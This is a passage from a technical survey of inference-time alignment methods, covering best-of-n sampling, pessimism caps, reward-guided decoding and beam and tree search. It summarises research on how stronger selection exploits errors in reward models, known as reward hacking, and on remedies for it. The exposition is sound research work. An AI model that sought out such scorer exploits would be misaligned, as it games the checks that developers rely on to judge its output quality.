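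Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, n and τ. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method with only one, called best-of-Poisson. For each question, the system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many drafts. The winner's percentile then has the density

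(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u))

A tilted distribution that uses the percentile u as its reward has a density proportional to e^(λu), where λ is 1/τ. The best-of-Poisson density has a very similar shape because its extra factor, (1 + μu), changes slowly compared with the exponential. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same average percentile, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution.

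This near-match depends on the reward being the percentile. Training normally uses raw scores, and exp(r/τ) can then give a very large weight to a draft that scores far above the others, whereas its percentile cannot exceed 1. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates training on ranks, which may give a different policy from training on raw scores. Ordinary best-of-n also matches a tilted distribution exactly if the reward is log u, where u is the percentile, and τ is 1/(n−1), since exp((n−1) log u) equals u^(n−1). The connection is looser with raw scores, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites a proof that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution asymptotically, under simplifying assumptions.

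### The winner's curse

In best-of-n, the winning draft's score is too high on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero over all drafts, because a draft can come first either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term economists use for auctions where every bidder estimates an item's value and the highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high.

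This alone doesn't make more drafts harmful. When errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the background example, a higher score still means a better response on average. If the error and the true reward each have a variance of 1, the winning draft's average true reward rises from 1.25 with 16 drafts to 2.3 with 1,000.

The true reward falls as more drafts are sampled only if overrated drafts are concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else but has a true reward of zero, while every other draft's true reward equals its percentile. The expected true reward is 0.50 with a single draft, 0.94 with 31, and 0.90 with 100. With 1,000 drafts, the chance of drawing at least one exploit is 63 percent, and the expected true reward drops to 0.37.

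Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured the effect in simulated robots. A policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of arm movements, and a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to this simulator, such as random shifts of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, and used an unaltered copy to get the true scores.

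One analysis excluded every candidate sequence that a faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the highest-scoring one that remained. The number of choices that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter filter based on the same predictions could not have removed these choices, because the simulator had predicted no violation.

Selection still helped overall. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the robots completed the task safely in 43.8 percent of runs with one candidate and 47.0 percent with 75. An accurate simulator would have raised the figure to 49.8 percent. But on the hardest tasks in one group, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups because they showed the effect, so these figures show that safe completion can fall, but not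 how often it does. The scores also came from a simulator with errors added by hand, and a learned reward model may fail differently.

### When more drafts help and when they hurt

Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem about the possible shapes of this curve. Let R(u) be the average true reward of drafts whose score is at percentile u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

f(n) = ∫ R(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

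The theorem assumes that R is bounded and that a higher setting moves probability steadily toward higher percentiles. More exactly, two quantities must increase with u: the ratio of the density at a higher setting to the density at a lower one, and the derivative of the log density with respect to the setting. Best-of-n meets both conditions. For example, the ratio of the density for 16 drafts to the density for 4 is 4u^12, which increases with u. Best-of-Poisson also meets both, with μ as the setting.

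Under these assumptions, according to the theorem, f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four cases, which depend on how the true reward changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Effect of more drafts on true reward | Among the lowest-scoring drafts, a higher score means | Among the highest-scoring drafts, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
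| Steady gain | higher true reward | higher true reward |
| Rise, then fall | higher true reward | lower true reward |
| Fall, then rise | lower true reward | higher true reward |
| Immediate decline | lower true reward | lower true reward |

Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't imply that the true reward always falls eventually. If the true reward keeps rising with the score up to the highest scores, more drafts keep helping. The conditions in the table also describe the curve for all n above zero, whereas a real system starts with one draft. If the true reward rises with the score only among the very worst drafts, the peak can lie below n = 1, and developers will see the true reward fall from the second draft onward.

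Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it can fail if R changes direction twice. For example, R(u) = 10u − 18u² + 9.5u³ rises, dips and rises again. The expected true reward also changes direction twice, going from 1.375 with 1 draft to 1.467 with 2, 1.398 with 8 and 1.477 with 100. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if R changes direction at most once. A developer who doesn't know whether R meets that condition can't be sure that a drop in quality at eight drafts would continue with more.

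### Coverage and the reward model's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-n can come to some better policy π*, given a base policy and a reward model with errors. One part of the answer is coverage, meaning how readily the base policy produces the answers that π* would give. They measure it by

C = the average, over responses y drawn from π*, of π*(y) / π0(y)

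Suppose 5 percent of the base policy's drafts solve a maths problem, and π* is the base policy restricted to those drafts. Then π* produces each correct draft 20 times as often as the base policy does, so C is 20. A higher C means worse coverage.

The other part is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's drafts, ε². If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and n is large enough compared with C, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most about

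C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

up to constant factors. The first term shrinks as more drafts make it likelier that the set includes a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any draft up to n times more likely, including the ones that the reward model misjudges. The mean squared error on the selected drafts can therefore be as high as n·ε², and its square root limits the average error.

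The exploit in the earlier example shows that a low average error can still allow a large loss. If the reward model is exact on 999 drafts in 1,000 and wrong by a full point on the other, ε² is only 0.001, but at n = 1,000 the second term of the bound equals 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this order do occur for some combinations of base policy and reward model.

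The best n balances the two terms. For a fixed C, the resulting shortfall scales with ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while the smallest shortfall that any method could guarantee scales with ε. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The gap exists because raising n finds more good answers but also allows more exploitation of the reward model's errors, and best-of-n has no second setting to control these effects separately.

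The gap disappears if π* raises the probability of all its answers by a similar factor, as in the maths example, where every correct answer becomes 20 times more likely. On pass-or-fail tasks, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-n is close to optimal in a much wider range of cases. They judge a system by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the base policy, and measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of drafts. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it does poorly under Huang and colleagues' measure rely on rare answers with very high true reward, and a huge improvement adds no more to a win rate than a slight one.

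Win rate is a natural measure for a reward model trained on comparisons, since the data contain no absolute scores. It is less suitable if a few responses could do serious harm, because it counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one. By either measure, performance falls if n grows too large.

### Capping the effect of selection

Huang and colleagues' remedy, inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely any answer can become, regardless of the number of drafts. Its target distribution is

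π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Here β sets the strength of the limit, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The system first draws n drafts and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of drafts in order and returns the first one it accepts. The probability of accepting each draft is proportional to (r − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ. If the system accepts none, it returns one more draft without selection.

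The weight in this formula grows linearly with the score. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, an answer can become at most about 11 times as likely as under the base policy. A tilted distribution with τ at 0.1 could multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000.

Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the shortfall is at most about √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β, and this bound doesn't worsen as n increases. The true reward may still fall if it started above the level the bound guarantees. Setting β to ε/√C gives the best guarantee possible for any method, but C and ε depend on the true reward, so developers have to estimate β by trial.

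Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and up to 8,192 drafts per question. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n was 5.6 percent less accurate than the base policy. Pessimism was 0.9 percent more accurate than the base policy, a difference within the margin of error. With three larger reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 4 to 13 percent and stayed within 1.5 points of each other.

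These results used the best β for each setting, and finding it requires correct answers to measure accuracy, while best-of-n ran with a fixed, very large n. They are good evidence that pessimism protects against drawing too many drafts, but not that it beats a well-chosen n. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with the right n mostly did better in these experiments, or reached the same accuracy with fewer drafts.

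Sriraman and Block propose a simpler cap, in which the system draws N drafts and returns a random one from the top 1/M. With M at 16 and 1,600 drafts, it picks from the top 100. In the earlier example with one exploit per 1,000 drafts, this would return an exploit about 1.6 percent of the time, and drawing more drafts would not raise that rate. The expected true reward would be about 0.95, slightly above the peak for ordinary best-of-n. Sriraman and Block prove that the method's guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows, but developers still have to choose M, and the right value depends on how often the reward model misranks drafts, so they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.

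### Using true rewards to choose the settings

Khalaf and colleagues make the need for true rewards explicit. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, this means solving

∫ R(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

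Tuning soft best-of-n means finding the τ at which the true reward and the percentile are uncorrelated among the selected drafts. If they were still positively correlated, selecting more strictly would help.

The true scores could come from people or from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every draft. Developers need these scores only once, but the chosen setting is an average over the sampled prompts, so it may be too strict or too loose for a particular question. If the true reward switches between rising and falling more than once, the equation can have several solutions, some of which may not be the best setting.

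In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5 percent of responses, soft best-of-n with the best τ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when choosing among about 50 or more drafts.

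They also trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In runs where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n, τ or μ avoided the decline. In runs where the proxy's scores were misleading from the start, the best setting ignored those scores and returned a random draft.

Khattar and colleagues' robot results give some idea of how much softer selection can help when the errors are more varied. With 75 candidates, the best soft setting raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when a simulated arm responded too strongly, and from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when it responded too weakly. When the errors were in object positions, the best setting raised safe completion only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent. No one setting was best for every type of error, so a developer would need to know which errors to expect.

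### Penalizing unfamiliar drafts

The methods so far treat every high-scoring draft alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to identify the drafts that the reward model is likely to misjudge. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the base policy. On unfamiliar responses, its predictions should be worse. The system subtracts this prediction error from the score and selects the draft with the highest

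r(x, y) − λ · (squared prediction error)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yu and colleagues call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

On GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and OASST as the reward model, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 drafts. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 drafts.

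One example suggests that part of the improvement may come from rejecting drafts with unusual formatting, which on this benchmark is a good sign of a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 drafts for a problem about amounts of laundry, the reward model gave the top score to a long, step-by-step solution that reached the wrong number and left out the required answer format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place.

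Larger versions of the predictor reproduced the activations more accurately but gave lower accuracy on the maths problems, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. The choice of target also mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 drafts reached at most 74.9 percent.

They also applied the GSM8K predictor to harder tasks without retraining it. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, ordinary best-of-n fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent with 512 drafts, while caution fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar draft worked best, with a peak of 22.9 percent and 22.1 percent with 512 drafts. Familiarity alone also did better than combining it with the reward model's scores on MATH-500, a set of harder maths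 problems. On both benchmarks the reward model's scores made the selection worse, and a smaller penalty would have given them more influence.

Training the predictor requires only prompts and the base policy's responses, with no labels for true quality. Yu and colleagues did need such labels to compare values of λ by accuracy, though on GSM8K any value from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well. The penalty also can't separate exploits from unusually good answers if both differ from the base policy's usual responses. This may do little harm on school maths problems, where most correct solutions resemble one another. It could do more harm on open-ended questions, where the best draft may be valuable because the base policy rarely writes anything like it.

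## Reward-guided decoding and tree search: scoring unfinished outputs

Best-of-n sampling scores only complete drafts. If a draft about the wine stain goes wrong in its first sentence, the chatbot still writes the rest before the reward model gives it a low score. Reward-guided decoding and tree search score the response while the chatbot is writing it and steer the chatbot toward promising continuations. But labellers compared complete answers, so a reward model trained on their choices may inaccurately score a fragment such as "First, blot the stain with a".

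### The exact rule for the next token

In theory, every fragment has a correct score. The tilted distribution gives a complete response y a probability proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/τ), and this also determines how probable each next token should be. Write s for an unfinished response, or prefix. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all complete responses that begin with s gives

π*(s) = π0(s) · V(s) / Z, where V(s) is the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over the base policy's completions of s

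The probability of token a after s is π*(sa)/π*(s), where sa is the prefix with a added. Z cancels, leaving

π*(a given s) = π0(a given s) · V(sa) / V(s)

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a chatbot that applied this rule at every token would sample exactly from the tilted distribution without any training.

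Suppose the chatbot can begin its answer with "Blot" or "Soak". Half of the base policy's completions of "Blot" score 2 and the other half score 0, while every completion of "Soak" scores 1. With τ at 1, V is about 4.2 after "Blot" and 2.7 after "Soak", so the rule multiplies the odds of "Blot" by about 1.5. The rule favors "Blot" even though both openings have an average score of 1, because the exponential gives extra weight to high-scoring completions.

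V(s) is hard to compute because it averages over every way the response could continue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10^470 continuations. Estimating the average by sampling also takes a lot of compute. Ten completions for each of 20 candidate tokens, at each of 200 positions, would mean 40,000 completions for one answer. Ten samples could also miss the rare high-scoring completions that dominate the average when τ is small.

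Developers therefore train a value function, a network that estimates V(s) from the prefix alone. They sample complete responses from the base policy, score them, cut them off at various points, and adjust the network to minimize the average of

(V̂(s) − exp(r(y)/τ))²

Predicting the average minimizes squared error, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, V̂ would equal V. In practice, learned value functions have their own errors in addition to the reward model's.

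Some methods instead score a prefix by the average reward of its completions, which is 1 for both "Blot" and "Soak". *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the reward of the best possible completion, which is 2 for "Blot" and 1 for "Soak". The exact rule's score, expressed on the reward's scale, is τ log V(s). It lies between the other two, approaching the average reward when τ is large and the best reward when τ is small. For "Blot" with τ at 1, it is 1.43. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also considers the best completions, predicting how much the top score could rise with more samples from a prefix. It divides a fixed budget between writing new prefixes and completing existing ones.

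### Reweighting one token at a time

The simplest kind of guidance skips the value function and applies an ordinary reward model to the prefixes. A 2024 method called ARGS works this way. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give its score for each candidate token as

log π0(a given s) + β · r(sa)

where β sets the strength of the guidance. The chatbot then takes the highest-scoring token, or samples one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and repeats this for the next position.

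Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted only to complete responses can assign any score to a prefix, because its training loss never involves prefixes. For example, it could score every prefix zero and still rank complete responses perfectly. Guidance would then leave the base policy unchanged until the last token. A real network will usually do better, since one that penalizes insults in complete responses will probably also penalize a prefix containing an insult. But it may also penalize a good prefix for stopping mid-sentence.

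*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains its reward model to score unfinished outputs. The model, a small version of GPT-2, learns from texts annotated with the amount of some attribute, and it is trained to predict a text's final score from every prefix. At each position, the method scores k candidate tokens and adjusts their probabilities. With 20 candidates and 200 positions, that is 4,000 scores per response, but each takes little compute because the network reuses its earlier computations and processes only the newest token. However, the scores reflect how the annotated texts continued, and the chatbot might continue the same prefix differently.

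Rashid and colleagues instead train a Bradley–Terry model on prefixes. They cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length and assume that the preferred response also has the better beginning. This assumption is often false for a single pair, but with enough data the score gap between two prefixes gives the probability that the first leads to the preferred response. In their experiments, the method beat ARGS and performed about as well as training the chatbot. But it doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution for complete responses, because its token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two tilted distributions, one for each prefix length.

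Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a value function to predict the average reward of the base policy's completions of a prefix. One version learns directly from the rewards of sampled responses. Another, CD-Q, learns to match the reward model on complete responses and, for each unfinished prefix, to match the average value of the prefixes one token longer. Developers have to retrain either version if they change the reward model.

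The chatbot then samples each token with probability proportional to π0(a given s) exp(λV̂(sa)), where λ sets the strength of the guidance. This rule is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence separately at each token, but it differs from the exact rule for complete responses. In the earlier example, it would leave the odds of "Blot" unchanged because both openings have the same average reward.

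Mudgal and colleagues also guide the chatbot in blocks of M tokens. It writes K candidate blocks, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. When the reward was the length of the response, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding by block worked much better than guiding by single token but still fell short of best-of-n, and shorter blocks generally gave worse results. Inaccurate value functions may be part of the reason. On complete responses from the test set, they picked the preferred one only 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model they were meant to imitate.

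### Beam search with a process reward model

Beam search keeps several prefixes and extends them together. In mathematics, it usually adds a whole solution step at a time and uses a process reward model to score the steps. Developers can train this model on human judgments of whether each step is correct. They can also have the base policy finish the solution several times from each step and use the share of correct answers as the label, in which case the model is a value function. The two kinds of label can disagree, because the policy may usually fail after a correct step that doesn't help solve the problem, or usually recover from a mistake.

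Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used the second kind. They had first trained a reward model on a public set of human labels, but even best-of-n sampling easily exploited it. They suspected this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while their own came from Google's PaLM 2.

With 16 beams and a width of 4, the search begins with 16 versions of the first step. The process reward model scores all of them, and the search keeps the best four. The chatbot then writes four versions of the next step for each, which makes 16 candidates again. A ten-step solution therefore needs 160 scores. At the end, the search adds up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

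Beam search beat best-of-n on competition problems from the MATH benchmark when budgets were small, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. The results also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the base policy solved each problem. Beam search got worse on the easiest two-fifths of problems as the budget grew, but it consistently beat best-of-n on the next two-fifths. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

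The search appears to have exploited the process reward model, since some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing and others had only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues argue that on easy problems the model's scores are already mostly right, so stronger optimization mainly amplifies any irrelevant features the model has learned to reward. On harder problems, the base policy seldom finds the answer unaided, so guidance helps more.

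Snell and colleagues also tried looking ahead: to score a step, they had the chatbot write up to three more steps and the process reward model score the result. This should have made the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same computation budget. The extra steps used computation that could have gone into more candidates, and they also suspect stronger exploitation of the process reward model.

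### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by the game-playing program AlphaZero, can return to a prefix it has set aside, which beam search cannot do. It builds a tree of prefixes by repeating four operations.

The first is selection. Starting from the prompt, the search moves down the tree, choosing at each branch the child with the highest

average value + c · √(log N / n)

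where N counts the visits to the parent, n counts the visits to the child, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose one opening step has an average value of 0.6 over eight visits and another has 0.5 over two. With c at 0.5, they score 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the less familiar one.

When the search reaches a prefix with no children, it expands the tree by having the base policy write one or more next steps. It then evaluates a new prefix, either with a value function or by having the base policy finish the response and scoring the result. The last operation, backup, updates the running average of every prefix on the path with this value and raises their visit counts. If the new value is 0.2, the second opening's average falls to 0.4 and its selection score to 0.85. The first opening's selection score is now 0.87, so the search returns to it. When the budget runs out, the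 system follows the most visited branches or returns the best complete response it has found.

Each pass of the search evaluates either a prefix or a finished response. To score prefixes, developers must first train a value function or process reward model. An ordinary reward model can score finished responses, but completing them makes each pass slower. Averaging scores over several passes reduces random errors, but not errors shared by all the responses that begin with the same prefix.

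Snell and colleagues regard their lookahead method as a version of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. They say exploration mostly helps to learn a value function, which they had already trained. But removing exploration also removes a chance for the search to recover when that value function misjudges an early step.

### How errors build up along a response

Under the exact rule, the correction factors V(sa)/V(s) cancel along the response because the numerator at one token is the denominator at the next. Only the final exp(r(y)/τ) and the constant Z remain. Unlike exact values, a learned value function's scores for the possible next tokens may not average to its score for the current prefix, and these mismatches multiply over the length of the response.

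Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where the base policy picks each letter equally often and the reward forbids *c*. The exact rule picks *a* and *b* with equal probability. If the value function overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10 percent, the model picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 to the expected 50, which is hard to notice because the count normally varies by about 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238 to the expected 5,000, nearly five times the normal variation. Every string still avoids *c*, but the distribution of strings barely overlaps with the one the reward defines.

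The errors don't build up this way if the value function is exact for some other reward, because the factors then cancel again. Value functions defined through the log-ratio between two policies, like the implicit reward in DPO, have this property. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such value functions seem to guide token choices better in practice.

Selecting at every step also moves the output further from the base policy than selecting once at the end. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence of their block method by the best-of-n formula times the number of blocks. With four continuations per block and eight blocks, the bound is about 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4, although both methods generate four responses' worth of text. Best-of-n would need about 440 drafts to reach 5.1 nats. Best-of-4 can make a response at most 4 times more likely than it is under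 the base policy, while eight rounds of selection can make it up to 4^8, or about 65,000, times more likely.

Step-wise search is attractive because it can find solutions that the base policy rarely writes in a single draft. If a correct solution needs 20 steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time, it will write the whole solution about once in a million drafts. A search that scores partial solutions reliably can find it by trying a few versions of each step.

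Search can find exploits in the same way. Suppose an exploit takes ten unusual steps in a row, each with a base probability of one in eight. The base policy produces it about once in a billion drafts, so best-of-32 has roughly 3 chances in 100 million of drawing it. A search that samples 32 versions of every step produces it 87 percent of the time if the scorer ranks the exploit's next step first whenever it appears. Such an exploit would probably never appear in a test of the reward model on ordinary drafts.

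### Overestimation in wider beams

The winner's curse from best-of-n sampling applies at every step of beam search. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to predict how wide a beam can be before this outweighs the benefit. They suppose that each step has n candidates, of which one is correct and the rest are equally wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, but the best wrong candidate gets the luckiest of n − 1 draws, which raises its score by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This exceeds Δ once n passes

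1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

In their search, each of k beams produces k continuations, so n is k², and the predicted limit on k is the square root of the limit on n, rounded down. When Δ equals σ, the limit on k is 1, which means no selection. The limit rises to 2 when Δ is 2σ and to 9 when Δ is 3σ.

Dalal and colleagues tested widths 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They scored outputs with either perplexity, which measures how well the chatbot predicts its own text and needs no extra training, or a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

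| Chatbot | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

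Search guided by perplexity gave no real benefit at any width. The declines under perplexity are less certain than the lack of benefit, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. With the process reward model, all three chatbots did best at width 4, the widest tested, so the experiment doesn't show where wider search stops helping. Testing wider searches was impractical, since one run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on a single processor.

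The formula also doesn't fully explain such declines. It assumes exactly one correct candidate however large the pool, so widening the search adds only wrong ones. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same, normally distributed noise alone would not make wider selection harmful, just as it doesn't in best-of-n. A real decline therefore needs another cause. For instance, selecting by perplexity may favour fluent but wrong steps over correct but less predictable ones. Dalal and colleagues found 25 biology questions where the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, and the search's answer always had the better perplexity. But they picked these questions because the search had failed, so the examples don't show how often selecting for better perplexity leads to a wrong answer.

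### Does the search beat independent sampling?

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search guided by a process reward model with repeated sampling, counting the problems for which at least one complete solution was correct. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, beam search led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution per problem. It had fallen behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. Beam search fell behind even though it generated eight candidates for each prefix it kept.

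To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang took unfinished solutions from failed searches and completed each one several times. In 77 to 89 percent of failures, the search had produced unfinished solutions that could lead to the right answer but discarded them all. This happened most often when few of the candidates could lead to the right answer.

Yu, Li and Wang found that search does worst on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that it does worst on easy ones, but the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues scored only the system's final answer, which best-of-n also has to choose with an imperfect scorer. Yu, Li and Wang gave credit for any correct solution in the set, which favours independent sampling because its solutions are more varied. Their measure suits program code or formal proofs, where a computer can check every candidate. Snell and colleagues'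 measure is closer to what users see from a chatbot that has to give one answer.

The evidence for search is also mixed on final answers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that no tree search guided by a process reward model beat best-of-n, despite using more compute. The process reward model's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable deeper into a solution. The tree search with the best average rank was a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used scores only for complete solutions.

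Better step scores can still make a large difference. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters kept four prefixes and wrote up to 12 continuations of each. A scorer trained on both step labels and final answers beat one trained on final answers alone by 4.9 percent on two sets of maths problems. A scorer trained on pseudo-labels for the steps did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

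### Narrower beams and better step scores

Beam width combines two numbers that developers can set separately: how many continuations the search writes for each prefix, and how many prefixes it keeps. Writing more continuations makes it more likely that the search selects one whose score is too high, while keeping more prefixes makes it less likely that the search drops every good one. Dalal and colleagues used one number for both, but Yu, Li and Wang varied them separately. When they kept eight prefixes, writing more continuations did not increase the share of problems solved and sometimes reduced it. Keeping more prefixes narrowed the gap between selection by the scorer and perfect selection. Their results favour writing fewer continuations per prefix, but not keeping fewer prefixes.

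Developers can look for the right setting with a small trial that compares widths 1 and 2 on problems with known answers. Dalal and colleagues also suggest checking how close the top scores are, since selection is not much better than chance when they are nearly equal. In one subject, the margin between the best two candidates was below 0.1 in 44 percent of selections by perplexity, and in one case a correct path lost by 0.009.

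Random selection can also keep good prefixes from being discarded. Yu, Li and Wang sampled candidates with probabilities that rise with the score, much as soft best-of-n does for complete drafts. On MATH, single selections kept at least one viable prefix 2.8 to 6.1 percent more often, depending on the temperature. They didn't report how many more problems the full search would solve.

Calibration is meant to correct the scores themselves. A step score is calibrated if, among all prefixes that score 0.8, about 80 percent of completions succeed. Process reward models are often overconfident. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores to match measured success rates and estimates a range for each. Its system then uses less computation on problems where success looks likely, which reduced total computation without lowering accuracy. *Distributional Process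 Reward Models* (2026) extends this to the full range of possible success rates, so developers don't have to choose confidence levels in advance.

Beam search uses only the order of the scores, so an adjustment that keeps the order doesn't change its choices. Calibration helps more when the search uses the range of plausible success rates for each step. One step might have an estimated success rate of 0.8 but a plausible lower limit of 0.3, while another has an estimate of 0.7 and a lower limit of 0.6. A cautious search would prefer the second.

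### Going back, and scoring the whole response

A mistake may become obvious only a few tokens after a language model makes it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested erasing recent tokens at points where a small language model was about to make an error. The model completed the text correctly 33 percent of the time without erasing, 44 percent when the last two tokens were erased and it tried again, and 79 percent when eight were erased. These tests used known error locations, but a small trained verifier also worked well at deciding when to go back.

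At each move, Rohatgi and colleagues' sampling algorithm either adds a token a to the current prefix s, with weight π0(a given s) · V̂(sa), or erases the last token, with weight V̂(s). These weights make moves in each direction between two neighbouring prefixes equally frequent in the long run. From a complete response, the algorithm can only erase the last token, so the time it spends there depends only on the response's base probability and final score. Errors in the prefix scores therefore affect how long the algorithm takes, but not the relative probabilities of complete responses. The algorithm needs many more moves, and their number grows at least with the square of the response's length.

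The guarantee requires exact final scores. If these come from the reward model, the algorithm samples from the tilted distribution for that reward model, including any exploits that it scores too highly.

Another option is to use the reward model only to choose among finished responses. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a search that does this and keeps the prefixes to which the chatbot assigns the highest probability. They construct a case where the best next token always has a probability of 2 percent. Even with 156 samples at each prefix, the search loses the best response at least half the time, because rare tokens that are sampled by chance displace it. Discarding tokens that appear in too few of the samples greatly reduces the number of samples needed. But the proof assumes that every prefix of the best response is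 more probable per token than any rival of the same length. It doesn't cover cases where the chatbot assigns a good answer a lower probability than a bad one, which is where a reward model could help most.

Yu, Li and Wang keep the reward-guided search but complete each candidate once and use the same scorer on the full solution. Using only this score worked better than mixing it with the prefix score, and raised the success rate of individual selections by 1.7 percent on MATH and 6.0 percent on problems of a difficulty missing from the training data. With 64 candidates per step, a ten-step solution requires 640 completions. A single completion is also a noisy measure of a prefix's quality, since a good prefix can end badly by chance. The search can still choose a bad candidate if the scorer rates its completion too highly.

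## The same reward model used both ways: what comparisons show

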